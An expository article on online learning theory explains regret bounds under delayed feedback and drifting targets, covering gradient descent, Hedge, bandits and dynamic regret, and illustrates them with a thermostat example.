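# Regret bounds for online learning with delayed feedback and drifting targets

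## Online learning and regret

Online learning is a branch of machine learning theory about making repeated decisions, where each decision brings a loss and each loss gives some information about how to decide next. Most machine learning trains a model on one set of data and then uses it on another. An online learner keeps learning as it makes decisions, with no guarantee that future data will resemble past data. A regret bound is a theorem that limits how much worse the learner can do, over a whole run of decisions, than some standard of comparison. In the simplest bounds, feedback arrives immediately and the standard is one fixed decision. Much of the later theory examines how these bounds change when feedback is delayed and the best decision keeps changing.

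The idea of regret is older than machine learning. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) traces it to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 compared the payoff of an action with that of the best action in the same circumstances. James Hannan applied the idea to repeated games in 1957. *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) introduced the modern setting, online convex optimization. Its intended uses include farm and factory production, where producers learn what their goods are worth only after making them.

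### One round

Setting an office thermostat once a day is an example of online learning. Each day is a round, and there are T rounds. In round t, the learner picks a setting x_t between 15 and 25 °C without knowing the day's ideal temperature y_t, which depends on the weather, who comes in and what they wear. The learner then suffers a loss f_t(x_t) = |x_t − y_t|, the number of degrees between the setting and the ideal. Finally, the learner receives feedback that the office was too cold or too warm and uses it to choose the next setting.

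Suppose the setting starts at 20 degrees and, after each day, moves half a degree toward that day's ideal. On the first day the ideal is 22, so the loss is 2 and the setting rises to 20.5. On the second day the ideal is 21, so the loss is 0.5 and the setting rises to 21. On the third day the ideal is 20, so the loss is 1 and the setting falls to 20.5. The total loss over the three days is 3.5 degrees.

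*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) explains why the theory needs some limits on this game. If losses could be any size, an opponent could make the first one huge and the rest tiny, and the learner would never recover from its first mistake. If the set of possible decisions were infinite and had no structure, the opponent could assign a high loss to whatever the learner chose and keep some untried decision free of loss forever. The theory prevents this by setting two limits, R and G. R is the radius of the set of allowed decisions. For the thermostat, which can be set up to 5 degrees either side of 20, R is 5. G is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance between decisions. For the thermostat, G is 1, because changing the setting by one degree changes the loss by at most one degree.

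The remaining assumption is convexity. A loss function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph, so that the curve is bowl-shaped or V-shaped or straight. What the proofs use is a consequence of this: a line that touches the graph of a convex function at one point, with the slope the function has there, stays on or below the graph everywhere else. If g is the slope of the loss at the learner's decision x, then for any other decision u

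f(x) − f(u) ≤ g · (x − u).

The slope at a single point therefore limits how much better any other decision could have been, which is why a learner needs so little information. At the bottom of the V, where the thermostat's loss has a corner, any slope between −1 and 1 works. When the learner sets several quantities at once, x becomes a vector, g becomes the gradient, distance becomes Euclidean distance, and the rest of the argument stays the same.

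### Static regret and average regret

A cap on the total loss itself is too much to ask for. If the ideal temperature jumps about at random, every learner will do badly, and so would anyone else. The standard has to take account of how hard the sequence was. Static regret does this by comparing the learner with the best single decision in hindsight:

static regret = [f_1(x_1) + … + f_T(x_T)] − min over u of [f_1(u) + … + f_T(u)].

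The decision u on the right is the comparator. Over the three days above, the best fixed setting was 21, the median of the three ideals, with a total loss of 2. The learner's total loss was 3.5, so its static regret is 1.5 degrees. Dividing the regret by T gives the average regret, or excess loss per round, which is half a degree here.

If regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, say as 0.3T, the learner averages 0.3 worse per round than the best fixed decision, however long the game lasts, and has in effect learned nothing. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret falls towards zero, and in the long run the learner does as well per round as someone who knew the best fixed decision from the start. For example, a regret of 5√T means an average regret of 5/√T, which is 0.5 degrees after 100 days and 0.05 degrees after 10,000. Bringing the average down to ε takes (5/ε)²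 rounds, so reaching 0.1 degrees takes 2,500 days, or nearly seven years, and halving ε quadruples the time. Worst-case guarantees often improve this slowly.

Follow-the-Leader plays whatever decision would have been best over the past rounds. Orabona shows that this policy can work very well or fail completely. With squared losses and targets between 0 and 1, it predicts the average of past targets, and its regret after T rounds never exceeds 4 + 4 ln T, or about 41 for 10,000 rounds. It fails when decisions lie between −1 and 1 and the loss is a straight line through zero, with slope −0.5 in the first round and then 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. After each round, the past losses slightly favour one end of the range. Follow-the-Leader plays that end just as the slope reverses, so it loses 1 in every round after the first. Always playing 0 would have incurred no loss, so the regret is at least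 T − 3/2, which is about as bad as it can be.

### Online gradient descent

The cure is to move only a little at a time. Online gradient descent takes a step of size η against the slope of the latest loss, and if the step leads out of the allowed set it goes back to the nearest allowed point:

x_{t+1} = the allowed point nearest to x_t − η g_t.

The half-degree rule for the thermostat was online gradient descent with η = 0.5. Its regret bound has a short derivation, and the later bounds for delay and drift extend that derivation.

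Follow the squared distance between the learner's decision and some fixed comparator u. Going back to the nearest allowed point never increases the distance to a point inside the set, so expanding the square gives

|x_{t+1} − u|² ≤ |x_t − u|² − 2η g_t · (x_t − u) + η²G².

By convexity g_t · (x_t − u) is at least the regret of that round, f_t(x_t) − f_t(u). Put this in, rearrange, and the regret of one round is at most

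(|x_t − u|² − |x_{t+1} − u|²) / 2η + ηG²/2.

In other words, whenever the learner loses much more than u would have, it also moves closer to u, and it can only do that for so long. Summing over all rounds makes the intermediate distances cancel, and only the first remains. A learner that starts at the centre of the set is at most R away from any u, so

static regret ≤ R²/2η + ηG²T/2.

If we replace R with the actual starting distance of one degree, the right-hand side for the three thermostat days is 1.75, and the regret was 1.5.

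The step size pulls the two terms in opposite directions. The first is the price of a slow start, and small steps make it large. The second is the price of overreacting, since a large step chases each day's accident, and this price recurs every round. Orabona notes that it arises because the learner must commit before it sees the loss; with a look at the loss beforehand it would disappear. Over 100 days, steps of half a degree make both terms 25 and the bound 50. Steps ten times smaller give 252.5, and so do steps ten times larger. The best choice is η = R/(G√T), which makes the terms equal and yields

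static regret ≤ RG√T, and average regret ≤ RG/√T.

This choice requires T in advance. Hazan avoids that with steps that shrink as 1/√t, at the cost of a somewhat larger constant.

No algorithm can do much better in general. Suppose a fair coin decides each day whether the loss rises or falls by G for every degree of extra warmth. Every setting then has the same expected loss, so the learner can expect to do no better or worse than by staying at the centre. But after T tosses the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by an amount on the order of √T, and a comparator chosen in hindsight sits at whichever end of the range the surplus favoured. The learner's regret comes entirely from the comparator's hindsight, not from any avoidable mistake. Orabona uses a version of this argument to show that every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least about 0.71 RG√T when the set is an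 interval like the thermostat's, so the upper bound is at most a factor of √2 too high.

Losses with definite curvature, such as squared error, allow regret of order ln T, as in the guessing game above. The larger √T rate comes from assuming only convexity and the bounds R and G.

### Hedge

In some online learning problems, the learner chooses among a finite set of options, such as advisers or algorithms, instead of tuning a continuous parameter. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, give the example of a gambler who divides his stake among friends according to how well each is doing at betting on horses. Their algorithm, Hedge, starts by giving each of N experts the same weight. After every round, it multiplies each expert's weight by β raised to the power of that expert's loss, where β is between 0 and 1,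 so larger losses reduce the weight more. It then divides the next stake in proportion to the weights. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with a suitable β the regret against the best expert after T rounds is at most √(2T ln N) + ln N, whatever process generates the losses, even one that reacts to the gambler's allocation. The bound depends on the number of experts only through its logarithm. Over 10,000 rounds, it is about 217 for ten experts and about 379 for a thousand, which is less than 0.04 per round in both cases. Hedge can therefore combine many learners with only a small increase in the regret bound per round. For example, it can combine copies of online gradient descent with different step sizes when the right step size isn't known in advance.

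### What the learner sees, and where the losses come from

Hedge uses the loss of every expert, including those given little weight. It therefore requires full-information feedback, where the learner observes the whole loss function after each round, or at least its gradient at the decision it made. With bandit feedback, the learner observes only the loss of its own decision. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler who pulls one lever does not learn what the others would have paid. For example, a thermostat gets full information if its users report that they were two degrees too cold, but bandit feedback if it records only a discomfort of 2, which doesn't show whether to raise or lower the temperature.

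A bandit learner has to use some rounds to explore. It usually chooses at random and then corrects for the probability of its choice. If it picked an option with probability 1/10, it multiplies the observed loss by ten and counts zero for the options it did not pick, which makes the estimates correct on average. Orabona shows that Hedge run on such estimates has expected regret of at most √(2NT ln N) with N options, worse than full information by a factor of about √N. For convex losses on a continuous range, *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2004) shows how to run gradient descent without observing a gradient. The method perturbs the decision at random and estimates the slope from the single loss that results. These estimates are noisy, and the method's regret grows as T^(3/4), compared with T^(1/2) under full information.

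The other distinction is between adversarial and stochastic losses. Adversarial losses may be any sequence within the stated limits. Sometimes a real opponent influences them, as in Hazan's example of a spam filter, where spammers write their messages to get past it. More often, "adversarial" means only that the guarantee holds for every sequence, so it doesn't depend on a model of how the losses arise. Stochastic losses are random draws from a distribution, which in the basic case is the same every round. This can make regret much lower. In a stochastic bandit problem where the best option beats each of the others by a clear margin, a learner that keeps trying whichever option could still plausibly be the best has regret of order ln T, with a constant that grows as the margins shrink. Randomness alone doesn't ensure this improvement, since the losses in the coin-tossing example were stochastic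 and the regret was still of order √T.

### Late corrections and a moving target

The analysis so far has relied on two simplifying assumptions, one of which is a fixed comparator. Suppose the office wants 17 °C for half of the year and 23 °C for the other half. Any constant setting between the two is wrong by three degrees on average, so a learner with no static regret may still be off by three degrees every day. For this reason, Wan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-stationary Delayed Online Convex Optimization*, treat static regret as meaningful only where some fixed decision does well. They use dynamic regret instead, which measures the learner against a comparator that may change every round. Two natural measures of this change are the path length P, the total distance the comparator moves, and the drift rate v = P/T, the average distance it moves per round.

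The other simplifying assumption is prompt feedback. Wan and colleagues give the example of online advertising, where each loss depends on whether a user clicks, which may not be known until long after the user has seen the advertisement. Let d be the delay, with d = 1 when feedback arrives at the end of the same round, as assumed so far. With a longer delay, the learner acts on outdated feedback, and if the target is also moving, each correction points to where the target used to be. A target that drifts steadily by v per round moves a distance of dv in d rounds, which can increase the loss by as much as Gdv. This first estimate assumes that the learner can tell real movement from a single day's random variation, which the step-size trade-off showed is hard even when the target is fixed. The question is how large the error must be when feedback has delay d and the target moves v per round.

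## What late feedback costs when the target stays still

Setting the drift rate v to zero isolates the effect of delay. If the best temperature never changes, a ten-day-old complaint that the office was too cold is as useful for finding it as yesterday's complaint. Late feedback can still do harm, because the learner makes more decisions before it has learned much and may keep correcting an error it has already fixed. In the worst case this multiplies the regret bound by about √d, but in many settings the increase is much smaller.

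### Measuring delay

Let d_t be the delay in round t, so that the feedback arrives at the end of round t + d_t − 1, in time for the decision in round t + d_t. The delay is fixed if every d_t equals the same d. If delays vary, one can describe them by their maximum, their total D, or their average D/T. Another useful measure is the backlog, the number of past decisions whose feedback is still missing when the learner makes its next one. These measures can differ greatly, as in the following three patterns over 10,000 rounds.

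| Pattern | Maximum delay | Average delay | Largest backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every report takes 10 rounds | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| The first report takes 10,000 rounds, the rest are prompt | 10,000 | 2 | 1 |
| An outage holds back the first 1,000 reports until the end of round 1,000 | 1,000 | 51 | 999 |

*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) shows that the largest backlog never exceeds √(2D). The backlog during the outage comes very close to that limit.

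Delays, like losses, can be random or adversarial. Random delays are usually independent draws from one distribution. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) proves that the largest backlog is then modest, even if single delays can be arbitrarily long. With a mean delay of 10 rounds, the expected largest backlog over 10,000 rounds is at most about 47. Adversarial delays may follow any pattern, including an outage at the worst moment. The assumptions about losses and delays are separate, so a problem can combine random losses with adversarial delays.

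### Taking turns

Suppose every report about the office takes ten days to arrive. One solution is to use ten learners in rotation. The first sets the temperature on days 1, 11, 21 and so on, the second on days 2, 12, 22 and so on. The report on day 1 arrives at the end of day 10, before the first learner's next turn. The same is true for the other nine, so each learner can run as if there were no delay.

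Joulani and colleagues use this idea to convert any algorithm for prompt feedback into one for late feedback, without looking inside it. Let B(T) be the algorithm's regret bound over T rounds with prompt feedback. Each of d copies plays T/d rounds, and over those rounds it loses at most B(T/d) more than the best fixed decision for them. The comparator in the full game has to use a single decision in all the rounds, so it can't do better than the d separate best decisions put together. Adding up the copies gives

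static regret ≤ d · B(T/d).

For gradient descent, B(T) is RG√T, and the regret bound with delay d is RG√(dT). With RG = 1, a delay of 10 over 10,000 rounds gives ten copies, each with a regret bound of about 31.6. The total is 316, compared with 100 for prompt feedback. For the thermostat, where RG is 5, the bound on the average regret rises from 0.05 to 0.16 degrees.

Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002) introduced the rotation for fixed delays in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences*. Joulani and colleagues extended it to varying delays. In their version, a copy is busy until its feedback arrives, any free copy can take the next round, and the algorithm creates a new copy when all the others are busy. The number of copies is therefore one more than the largest backlog.

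Weinberger and Ordentlich also showed that no method can avoid the factor of √d in the worst case. Their proof uses losses that change only once every d rounds. In the coin-tossing version of the thermostat game, the coin is tossed every ten days and the result counts for all ten. The report on the first day of a block arrives at the end of the tenth, too late to use in that block. The game is therefore equivalent to one with prompt feedback, T/d rounds and losses d times as large. In 10,000 days there are 1,000 tosses, with a typical surplus of heads or tails of about √1,000, or 31.6. Each toss counts for ten days, so the comparator gains about 316 from hindsight. With the constant from Orabona's lower bound, the worst-case regret is at least 0.71RG√(dT), so the guarantee for the rotating copies is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

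### One learner with late corrections

Rotation needs memory for every copy, and with a delay of ten each copy uses only a tenth of the feedback. Qiu, Esposito and Zhang (2025), in *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback*, note that rotation also performs poorly in experiments. The obvious alternative is a single learner that applies each correction when it arrives.

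Late feedback can make the learner overshoot a fixed target. Suppose the ideal temperature is always 22, the setting starts at 20, and the learner moves it half a degree per report. With prompt feedback, the setting reaches 22 on day 5 and stays there. With a delay of 3 days, it first reaches 22 on day 7, but the reports from days 5 and 6 that it was too cold have yet to arrive, and they push it up to 23. Later reports that it is too warm push it down to 21, and it keeps swinging between 21 and 23 forever. Taking smaller steps reduces the size of the swings.

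Quanrud and Khashabi (2015), in *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays*, proved that with suitable steps, ordinary gradient descent copes well. Their proof follows the squared distance to the comparator u, as in the case without delay. The complication is that the learner measures the slope g at an old decision x_s but applies it at its current decision x. Convexity bounds the regret by g · (x_s − u), whereas the step changes the squared distance according to g · (x − u). The difference is g · (x_s − x), which is at most G times the distance the learner has moved while the gradient was on its way. During a fixed delay, d − 1 other gradients arrive, and each moves the learner by at most ηG. Hence

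static regret ≤ R²/2η + ηG²T/2 + ηG²(d − 1)T.

The best step size is R/(G√((2d − 1)T)), which gives a bound of RG√((2d − 1)T). For d = 1, this is the earlier bound. For d = 10 and T = 10,000, the bound without the constants R and G is 436, somewhat worse than the 316 for ten copies. The steps are then about a quarter of the size they would be with prompt feedback.

When delays vary, Quanrud and Khashabi count how many other gradients arrive while each one is outstanding, and find that the sum is at most 2D. The regret is therefore of order √D, or √(average delay × T). This can be much smaller than a bound based on the maximum delay. If only the first report is late, the maximum delay gives a bound of √(10,000 × 10,000) = 10,000, which is no guarantee, while the total delay gives 141. In the outage, the rotation needs 1,000 copies and its bound is 3,162, compared with 714 from the total delay.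 The learner doesn't need to know D beforehand, because it can add up the backlog as it goes and reduce its step size each time the running total doubles.

A few extreme delays can still make D large. The 2026 reduction by Ryabchenko and colleagues can abandon those rounds, and each abandoned round adds at most a constant to the regret. For example, if 20 reports take 5,000 rounds each and the rest are prompt, √D is about 330. Abandoning those 20 reduces the bound to about 120, again ignoring constants, with 20 for the abandoned rounds and 100 for the rest.

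The harm from delay depends on how far the learner moves while feedback is outstanding, so delay resembles a penalty on movement. *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret* (Qiu, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) makes this exact by converting the delayed problem into one with prompt feedback and a penalty for each unit of movement. The penalty is proportional to the number of missing gradients, so the learner should move most cautiously when the most gradients are missing.

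### Curved losses

For losses with definite curvature, rotation changes the usual ln T bound to d ln(T/d), so delay multiplies the bound by nearly d. In the standard example, the bound rises from about 9 to 69, still far below 316. Until recently, the bounds for varying delays were of order d_max ln T, where d_max is the maximum delay, so a single lost report could make them useless.

The 2025 paper by Qiu and colleagues replaces the maximum delay with the largest backlog, σ. It covers strongly convex losses, which curve at least as sharply as some fixed parabola, and its bound is of order

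min{σ ln T, √D} + ln T.

The proof compares the learner's decision with the one it would have made had all the feedback arrived. After t rounds, a single gradient is one of t, so it shifts the decision by only about 1/t. A backlog of σ gradients therefore shifts it by at most about σ/t, and summing over the rounds gives σ ln T. If only the first gradient is late, the backlog is 1 and the bound is about 18, whereas the older bound is about 92,000. For a fixed delay d, d ln T exceeds √(dT) once d is greater than T/(ln T)², which is about 118 for 10,000 rounds. With longer delays, the guarantee for curved losses is about the same as for any convex losses.

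The 2025 bound still depended on the maximum delay for exp-concave losses, a wider class that includes the logarithmic losses used in portfolio selection. Qiu, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback*, replaced the maximum delay with the backlog for this class also. Their algorithm does not require knowing in advance how curved the losses are. It runs several learners, each suited to a different kind of loss, and weights them by their results, much as Hedge does. When feedback on an old round arrives, the algorithm applies it to the weights that produced that round's decision, part of which it has kept in reserve. Handling different kinds of loss this way increases the bound only by factors of ln ln T, which is 2.2 after 10,000 rounds.

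### Bandits

The lower-bound argument fails when the learner sees only the loss of its own decision. If losses stay the same for d rounds, a bandit learner can try a different option in each round and collect d different observations about the same losses. Joulani and colleagues noticed this in 2013 and left open whether delay has to multiply the regret of a bandit learner.

In adversarial problems it does not. With N options and a fixed delay, the best achievable regret is of order

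√(NT) + √(dT ln N),

a rate that Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays*, take as their starting point. Its first term is the cost of exploration, which depends on how many observations the learner collects and not on when they arrive. The other is the cost of acting on old information, and it's the same as under full information. Rotation does worse because every copy has to explore all the options on its own, so its bound is √(dNT). With 100 options, a delay of 10 and 10,000 rounds, that is 3,162, compared with 1,000 + 679 for a learner that pools its observations.

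The same separation appears in other adversarial bandit problems. For convex losses on a continuous range, the 2026 reduction by Ryabchenko and colleagues gives regret of order √D + T^(3/4)√k, where k is the number of quantities the learner sets. The reduction orders events by when feedback arrives and splits the regret into the regret under prompt feedback and the effect of the learner's own movement while it waits. If the learner sets only a temperature, the second term is 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, and a fixed delay would have to reach 100 rounds for √D to be as large. Levy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation*, also obtains a separate √D term when the learner sees some information about each case before choosing from a finite set of policies.

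If losses are stochastic, delay adds even less regret. Independent draws from one distribution are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which round an observation comes from. Joulani and colleagues therefore keep a queue of observations for each option. When an ordinary bandit algorithm selects an option, it gets the next observation from that option's queue. If the queue is empty, the learner keeps playing the option until some feedback on it arrives. The algorithm runs as if there were no delay, and the only added regret comes from extra plays of inferior options. The number of extra plays of each is at most the largest number of its observations outstanding at once.

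When each option's average reward stays fixed, a delay of d rounds adds regret of order d, however long the game lasts. For two options whose average rewards differ by 0.2, Joulani and colleagues' bound for a delayed version of UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, is about 369 over 10,000 rounds without delay. A delay of 10 rounds adds at most nine plays of the worse option, which raises the bound by 1.8. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) extends the result to options described by several features. The extra regret is then of the order of the longest mean delay of any option and doesn't grow with the number of features. These results assume that delays don't depend on the outcomes.

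Random data also reduce the effect of delay under full information. *Online Learning with Local Permutations and Delayed Feedback* (2017) contrasts an adversarial regret rate of √(dT) with a stochastic one of √T + d. With d = 100 and T = 10,000, these are 1,000 and 200. But real data are rarely independent from one round to the next, and in the experiments of *Parallel Online Learning* (2011), delay quickly degraded learning when successive examples were correlated. The additive rate is therefore a safe expectation only where the order of the data carries no information.

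Liu, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays*, consider a continuous range of options where similar options have similar rewards. An office thermostat is an example if the only feedback is the degree of discomfort. Their algorithms start with a coarse grid and refine it where rewards look best. With z measuring how quickly the set of nearly optimal options grows as the grid gets finer, the regret is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

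T^((z+1)/(z+2)) + √D.

This holds for adversarial and stochastic rewards, although z is defined differently in each case. The √D delay term for stochastic rewards, which may seem high next to the additive results above, comes from allowing any pattern of delays, since an outage can create a backlog of order √D. When delays are short and even, an earlier analysis of the same stochastic algorithm gives a better bound. With z = 1 and a constant delay of 10 over 10,000 rounds, its delay term is about 100, compared with 316 for √D. The new bound is better when a few delays are extremely long.

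### Following up only some decisions

All of these bounds assume that the learner eventually receives feedback on every round, or can do without what it misses. In practice, following up on a decision may take resources. A website has to keep a session open to find out whether a visitor buys something, and a clinical trial can monitor only so many patients at once. The 2025 paper by Ryabchenko and colleagues therefore gives the learner a capacity C, the maximum number of pending rounds it can track at once. Feedback on any other round is lost.

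Under full information, a constant capacity is enough to achieve the usual rate for any fixed delay. This fits the lower bound, where losses were constant over each block of d rounds, so one observation per block would have revealed all the losses in it. When delays vary and the learner knows each one in advance, a capacity of order ln T is enough. Bandit learners need more capacity because each observation covers only one option. For a fixed delay, they need a capacity of order N/ln N or d, whichever is smaller.

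Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback*, extend this to continuous decisions. Their learner doesn't need to know delays in advance, but it must learn when each one ends, even for rounds it isn't tracking. It chooses at random which rounds to track and gives their feedback extra weight to make up for the others. With gradient feedback, a capacity of order ln T again preserves the usual rates up to logarithmic factors. With bandit feedback and convex losses, the T^(3/4) term grows by a factor of (1 + σ/C)^(1/4), which is about 1.8 for a learner that can track only a tenth of its largest backlog.

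### More rounds make up for any fixed delay

Dividing the general bound of RG√(dT) by T gives an average regret of RG√(d/T), which falls to zero for every fixed d. Reaching a tolerated level ε takes about

T = d(RG/ε)²

rounds, so the required time grows in proportion to the delay. For the thermostat and a tolerance of 0.1 degrees, reports that take ten days raise it from 2,500 days to 25,000, or about 68 years.

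Even if delays grow to order √T during the game, the average regret still falls as T^(−1/4). Ryabchenko and colleagues point out that regret proportional to T becomes unavoidable when the total delay is of order T², that is, when feedback typically takes a constant fraction of the game to arrive. So with a fixed target and any bounded delay, corrections don't have to arrive at any minimum speed, provided that the learner can wait. In the temperature example, the ideal temperature would have to stay the same for all 68 years.

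## What a moving target costs

Assume again that feedback is prompt (d = 1), to isolate the effect of a moving target. Drift is a harder problem than delay. More rounds make up for any fixed delay when the target is fixed, but if the target keeps moving at a constant rate, the worst-case average regret stays above a positive floor however many rounds are played.

### A comparator that moves

Dynamic regret compares the learner with a sequence of decisions u_1 to u_T:

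dynamic regret = [f_1(x_1) + … + f_T(x_T)] − [f_1(u_1) + … + f_T(u_T)].

In the three-day thermostat example, the ideals were 22, 21 and 20, and the learner's total loss was 3.5 degrees. A comparator that matches every ideal loses nothing, so the dynamic regret against it is 3.5, compared with a static regret of 1.5. Its path length P, the total distance it moves, is 2 degrees. If the comparator never moves, P is zero and dynamic regret equals static regret.

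No learner can keep dynamic regret low against every sequence. Suppose a coin toss sets each day's ideal setting to 19 or 21 degrees. Any setting between them is wrong by one degree on average, while a comparator that knows the tosses loses nothing, so the expected regret is at least one degree per day. *Tracking Slowly Moving Clairvoyant* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar game with squared losses to prove that worst-case regret grows in proportion to T if the path length is allowed to.

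Many papers use the best decision in each round as the comparator. Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, argue that this is too pessimistic when losses are partly random, because a learner that follows each round's optimum is fitting noise. They prefer bounds that hold for all comparator sequences at once. In the coin-toss office example, such a bound is weak against the comparator that follows every toss, but it still gives regret of order √T against a comparator fixed at 20 degrees.

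### Four measures of change

Path length is one of four common measures of change. A second, the variation budget V, caps the sum over all rounds of the largest change in any decision's loss or mean reward. A third is the number of switches, meaning rounds in which the losses change at all. The fourth comes from classification, where a concept is a rule that labels every case. It is the drift rate Δ, the probability that two successive target concepts label a random case differently.

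These measures can rank the same environments differently. Suppose the learner also predicts whether people in the office will complain of cold at a given room temperature. The target concept is that they complain whenever the temperature is below the day's ideal. Nine tenths of the temperature readings are spread evenly between 19 and 21 degrees, and the rest evenly between 21 and 25. The loss is one per degree of error when the office is full and half that when it is half empty.

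| Environment | Path length | Total variation | Switches | Total disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ideal jumps once, from 21 to 25 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| The ideal alternates between 20 and 20.2, changing ten times | 2 | 2 | 10 | 0.9 |
| The ideal stays at 20, but half the staff leave or return four times | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

Each measure ranks the environments differently. The jump to 25 is long but crosses few readings, while each move of 0.2 degrees crosses 9% of them. In the last environment, each change in attendance changes the loss by 2.5 at the extreme settings, which are 5 degrees from the ideal, but the best decision stays the same. Conversely, if a loss function is nearly flat, a tiny change can move its lowest point from one end of the range to the other, so V is small and P is large. Bounds that use different measures therefore can't be compared by their exponents alone.

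### The square-root rate

The proof for gradient descent followed the squared distance between the learner and a fixed comparator. If the comparator moves by a distance p, the squared distance grows by at most 4Rp, because no two allowed decisions are more than 2R apart. Over the whole game these moves add at most 4RP, and the rest of the proof stays the same:

dynamic regret ≤ (R² + 4RP)/2η + ηG²T/2.

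With the best step size, √(R² + 4RP)/(G√T), this becomes

dynamic regret ≤ G√(T(R² + 4RP)),

which is of order √(T(1 + P)).

Suppose the ideal temperature moves a total of 100 degrees over 10,000 days, so v is 0.01. The best step is then 0.45 degrees, and the bound is 4,500, or 0.45 degrees per day. The best step for a fixed target is only 0.05 degrees, and using it here raises the bound to 20,500, or 2.05 degrees per day. Larger steps are better when the target moves, even though they make the learner react more to each day's chance variation.

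Zhang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this order. They divide the rounds into blocks. The comparator stays fixed within each block and can cross the whole range between blocks, while the adversary plays the worst static game in every block. For the thermostat, a crossing is at most 10 degrees, so a path of 100 degrees is enough for ten blocks of 1,000 days. With Orabona's constant for an interval, each block adds at least about 112 to the regret, for a total of at least about 1,120. In general, the worst-case regret on an interval is at least about 0.5G√(RPT), which for long paths is a quarter of the upper bound.

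The best step size depends on P, which the learner rarely knows. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, Ader, runs copies of gradient descent whose step sizes double from one copy to the next, and weights their decisions as Hedge does. For 10,000 rounds, eight copies are enough, because for any path length one of them has a step size within a factor of two of the best. In the thermostat example, Ader's bound is about 8,400, compared with 4,500 when P is known. The weighting accounts for about 1,100 of the difference, and most of the rest comes from the imperfect step size and looser constants in the proof. A refined version needs only one gradient per round, taken at the combined decision and shared by all the copies.

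Predictable movement doesn't have to count towards P. If the learner has a model of how the target moves, such as a seasonal pattern, each copy can apply the model after its gradient step. The bound then counts only the comparator's departures from the model, provided the model never moves two decisions further apart.

The rate can also improve when losses are smooth, meaning their slopes change gradually. *Dynamic Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaces T in the bound with quantities that may be much smaller, such as the comparator's total loss, so the improvement is largest when some slowly moving sequence fits the data almost perfectly.

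### When the target is visible

The lower bound depends on the target being hard to locate. Each coin toss puts that day's best setting at one end of the range, so a single report reveals almost nothing about the best setting for the block. If every loss function shows exactly where the target is, the learner can play the previous round's best decision. Its error is then the distance the target has just moved, and Yang and colleagues bound the regret by 2RG + GP. For the thermostat this is 110, or 0.011 degrees per day, about a fortieth of the general bound. This is consistent with the lower bound because P is now the path of each round's own optimum, which in the coin-tossing game is far longer than the comparator's path.

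Exact gradients can be nearly as useful as exact targets. Mokhtari, Shahrampour and colleagues (2016), in *Online Optimization in Dynamic Environments*, assume that losses are both strongly convex and smooth, so that their curvature has a lower and an upper limit. A gradient step then multiplies the distance to the current optimum by a factor ρ of less than 1, after which the optimum moves. If e_t is the distance in round t,

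e_{t+1} ≤ ρe_t + |u_{t+1} − u_t|.

Summing over the rounds bounds the total distance by (e_1 + P)/(1 − ρ), so the regret is of order 1 + P. With ρ = 1/2 and a target that moves 0.01 degrees per day, the learner ends up 0.02 degrees behind. Yang and colleagues obtain the same rate for smooth losses without strong convexity, as long as the slope is zero at each optimum. A thermostat that receives only reports of "too cold" or "too warm" doesn't meet these conditions, since the slope of its loss is the same for small and large errors.

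For strongly convex and smooth losses, *Improved Analysis for Dynamic Regret of Strongly Convex and Smooth Functions* (2020) analyzes an algorithm that takes several gradient steps per round. The paper bounds the algorithm's regret by the smallest of the path length, the sum of the squared moves, and the total change in the loss functions. If the target makes 10,000 moves of 0.01 degrees, the path length is 100 but the sum of squares is 1. The path length is smaller for a single move of 10 degrees, at 10 compared with 100 for the square.

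Noise in the gradients removes most of this advantage. Yang and colleagues prove that if gradients contain random errors and losses are only convex, no algorithm can improve on the order √(PT) in general. With curved losses the result lies in between. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, bound the expected squared distance to the target after t rounds, up to a constant factor, by

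(1 − μη)^t × (initial distance)² + ησ²/μ + (v/μη)².

Here μ measures the curvature and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise. The first term decays over time. The second comes from reacting to noise and grows with the step size, while the third comes from lagging behind the target and shrinks as the step size grows.

For a thermostat with losses of half the squared error, μ is 1. If reports have a random error of one degree and the target moves 0.01 degrees per day, the best step size is 0.058, which is similar to averaging the last 17 reports. The noise term is then 0.058 and the drift term 0.029, so the typical error is about 0.3 degrees, up to a constant factor. If the target moved more than a quarter of a degree per day, Cutler and colleagues' formula would give the largest step their analysis allows, as if there were no noise. For slower drift, they recommend starting with large steps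 and reducing them in stages to the best size, which reaches the same accuracy sooner than using the best size throughout.

### Changing rewards under bandit feedback

A bandit learner has a further problem, because an option can improve while the learner isn't trying it. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, study rewards between 0 and 1 whose means may change within a variation budget V. With N options, they find that the best possible worst-case regret is of order

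(NV)^(1/3) T^(2/3),

up to a factor that is logarithmic in N.

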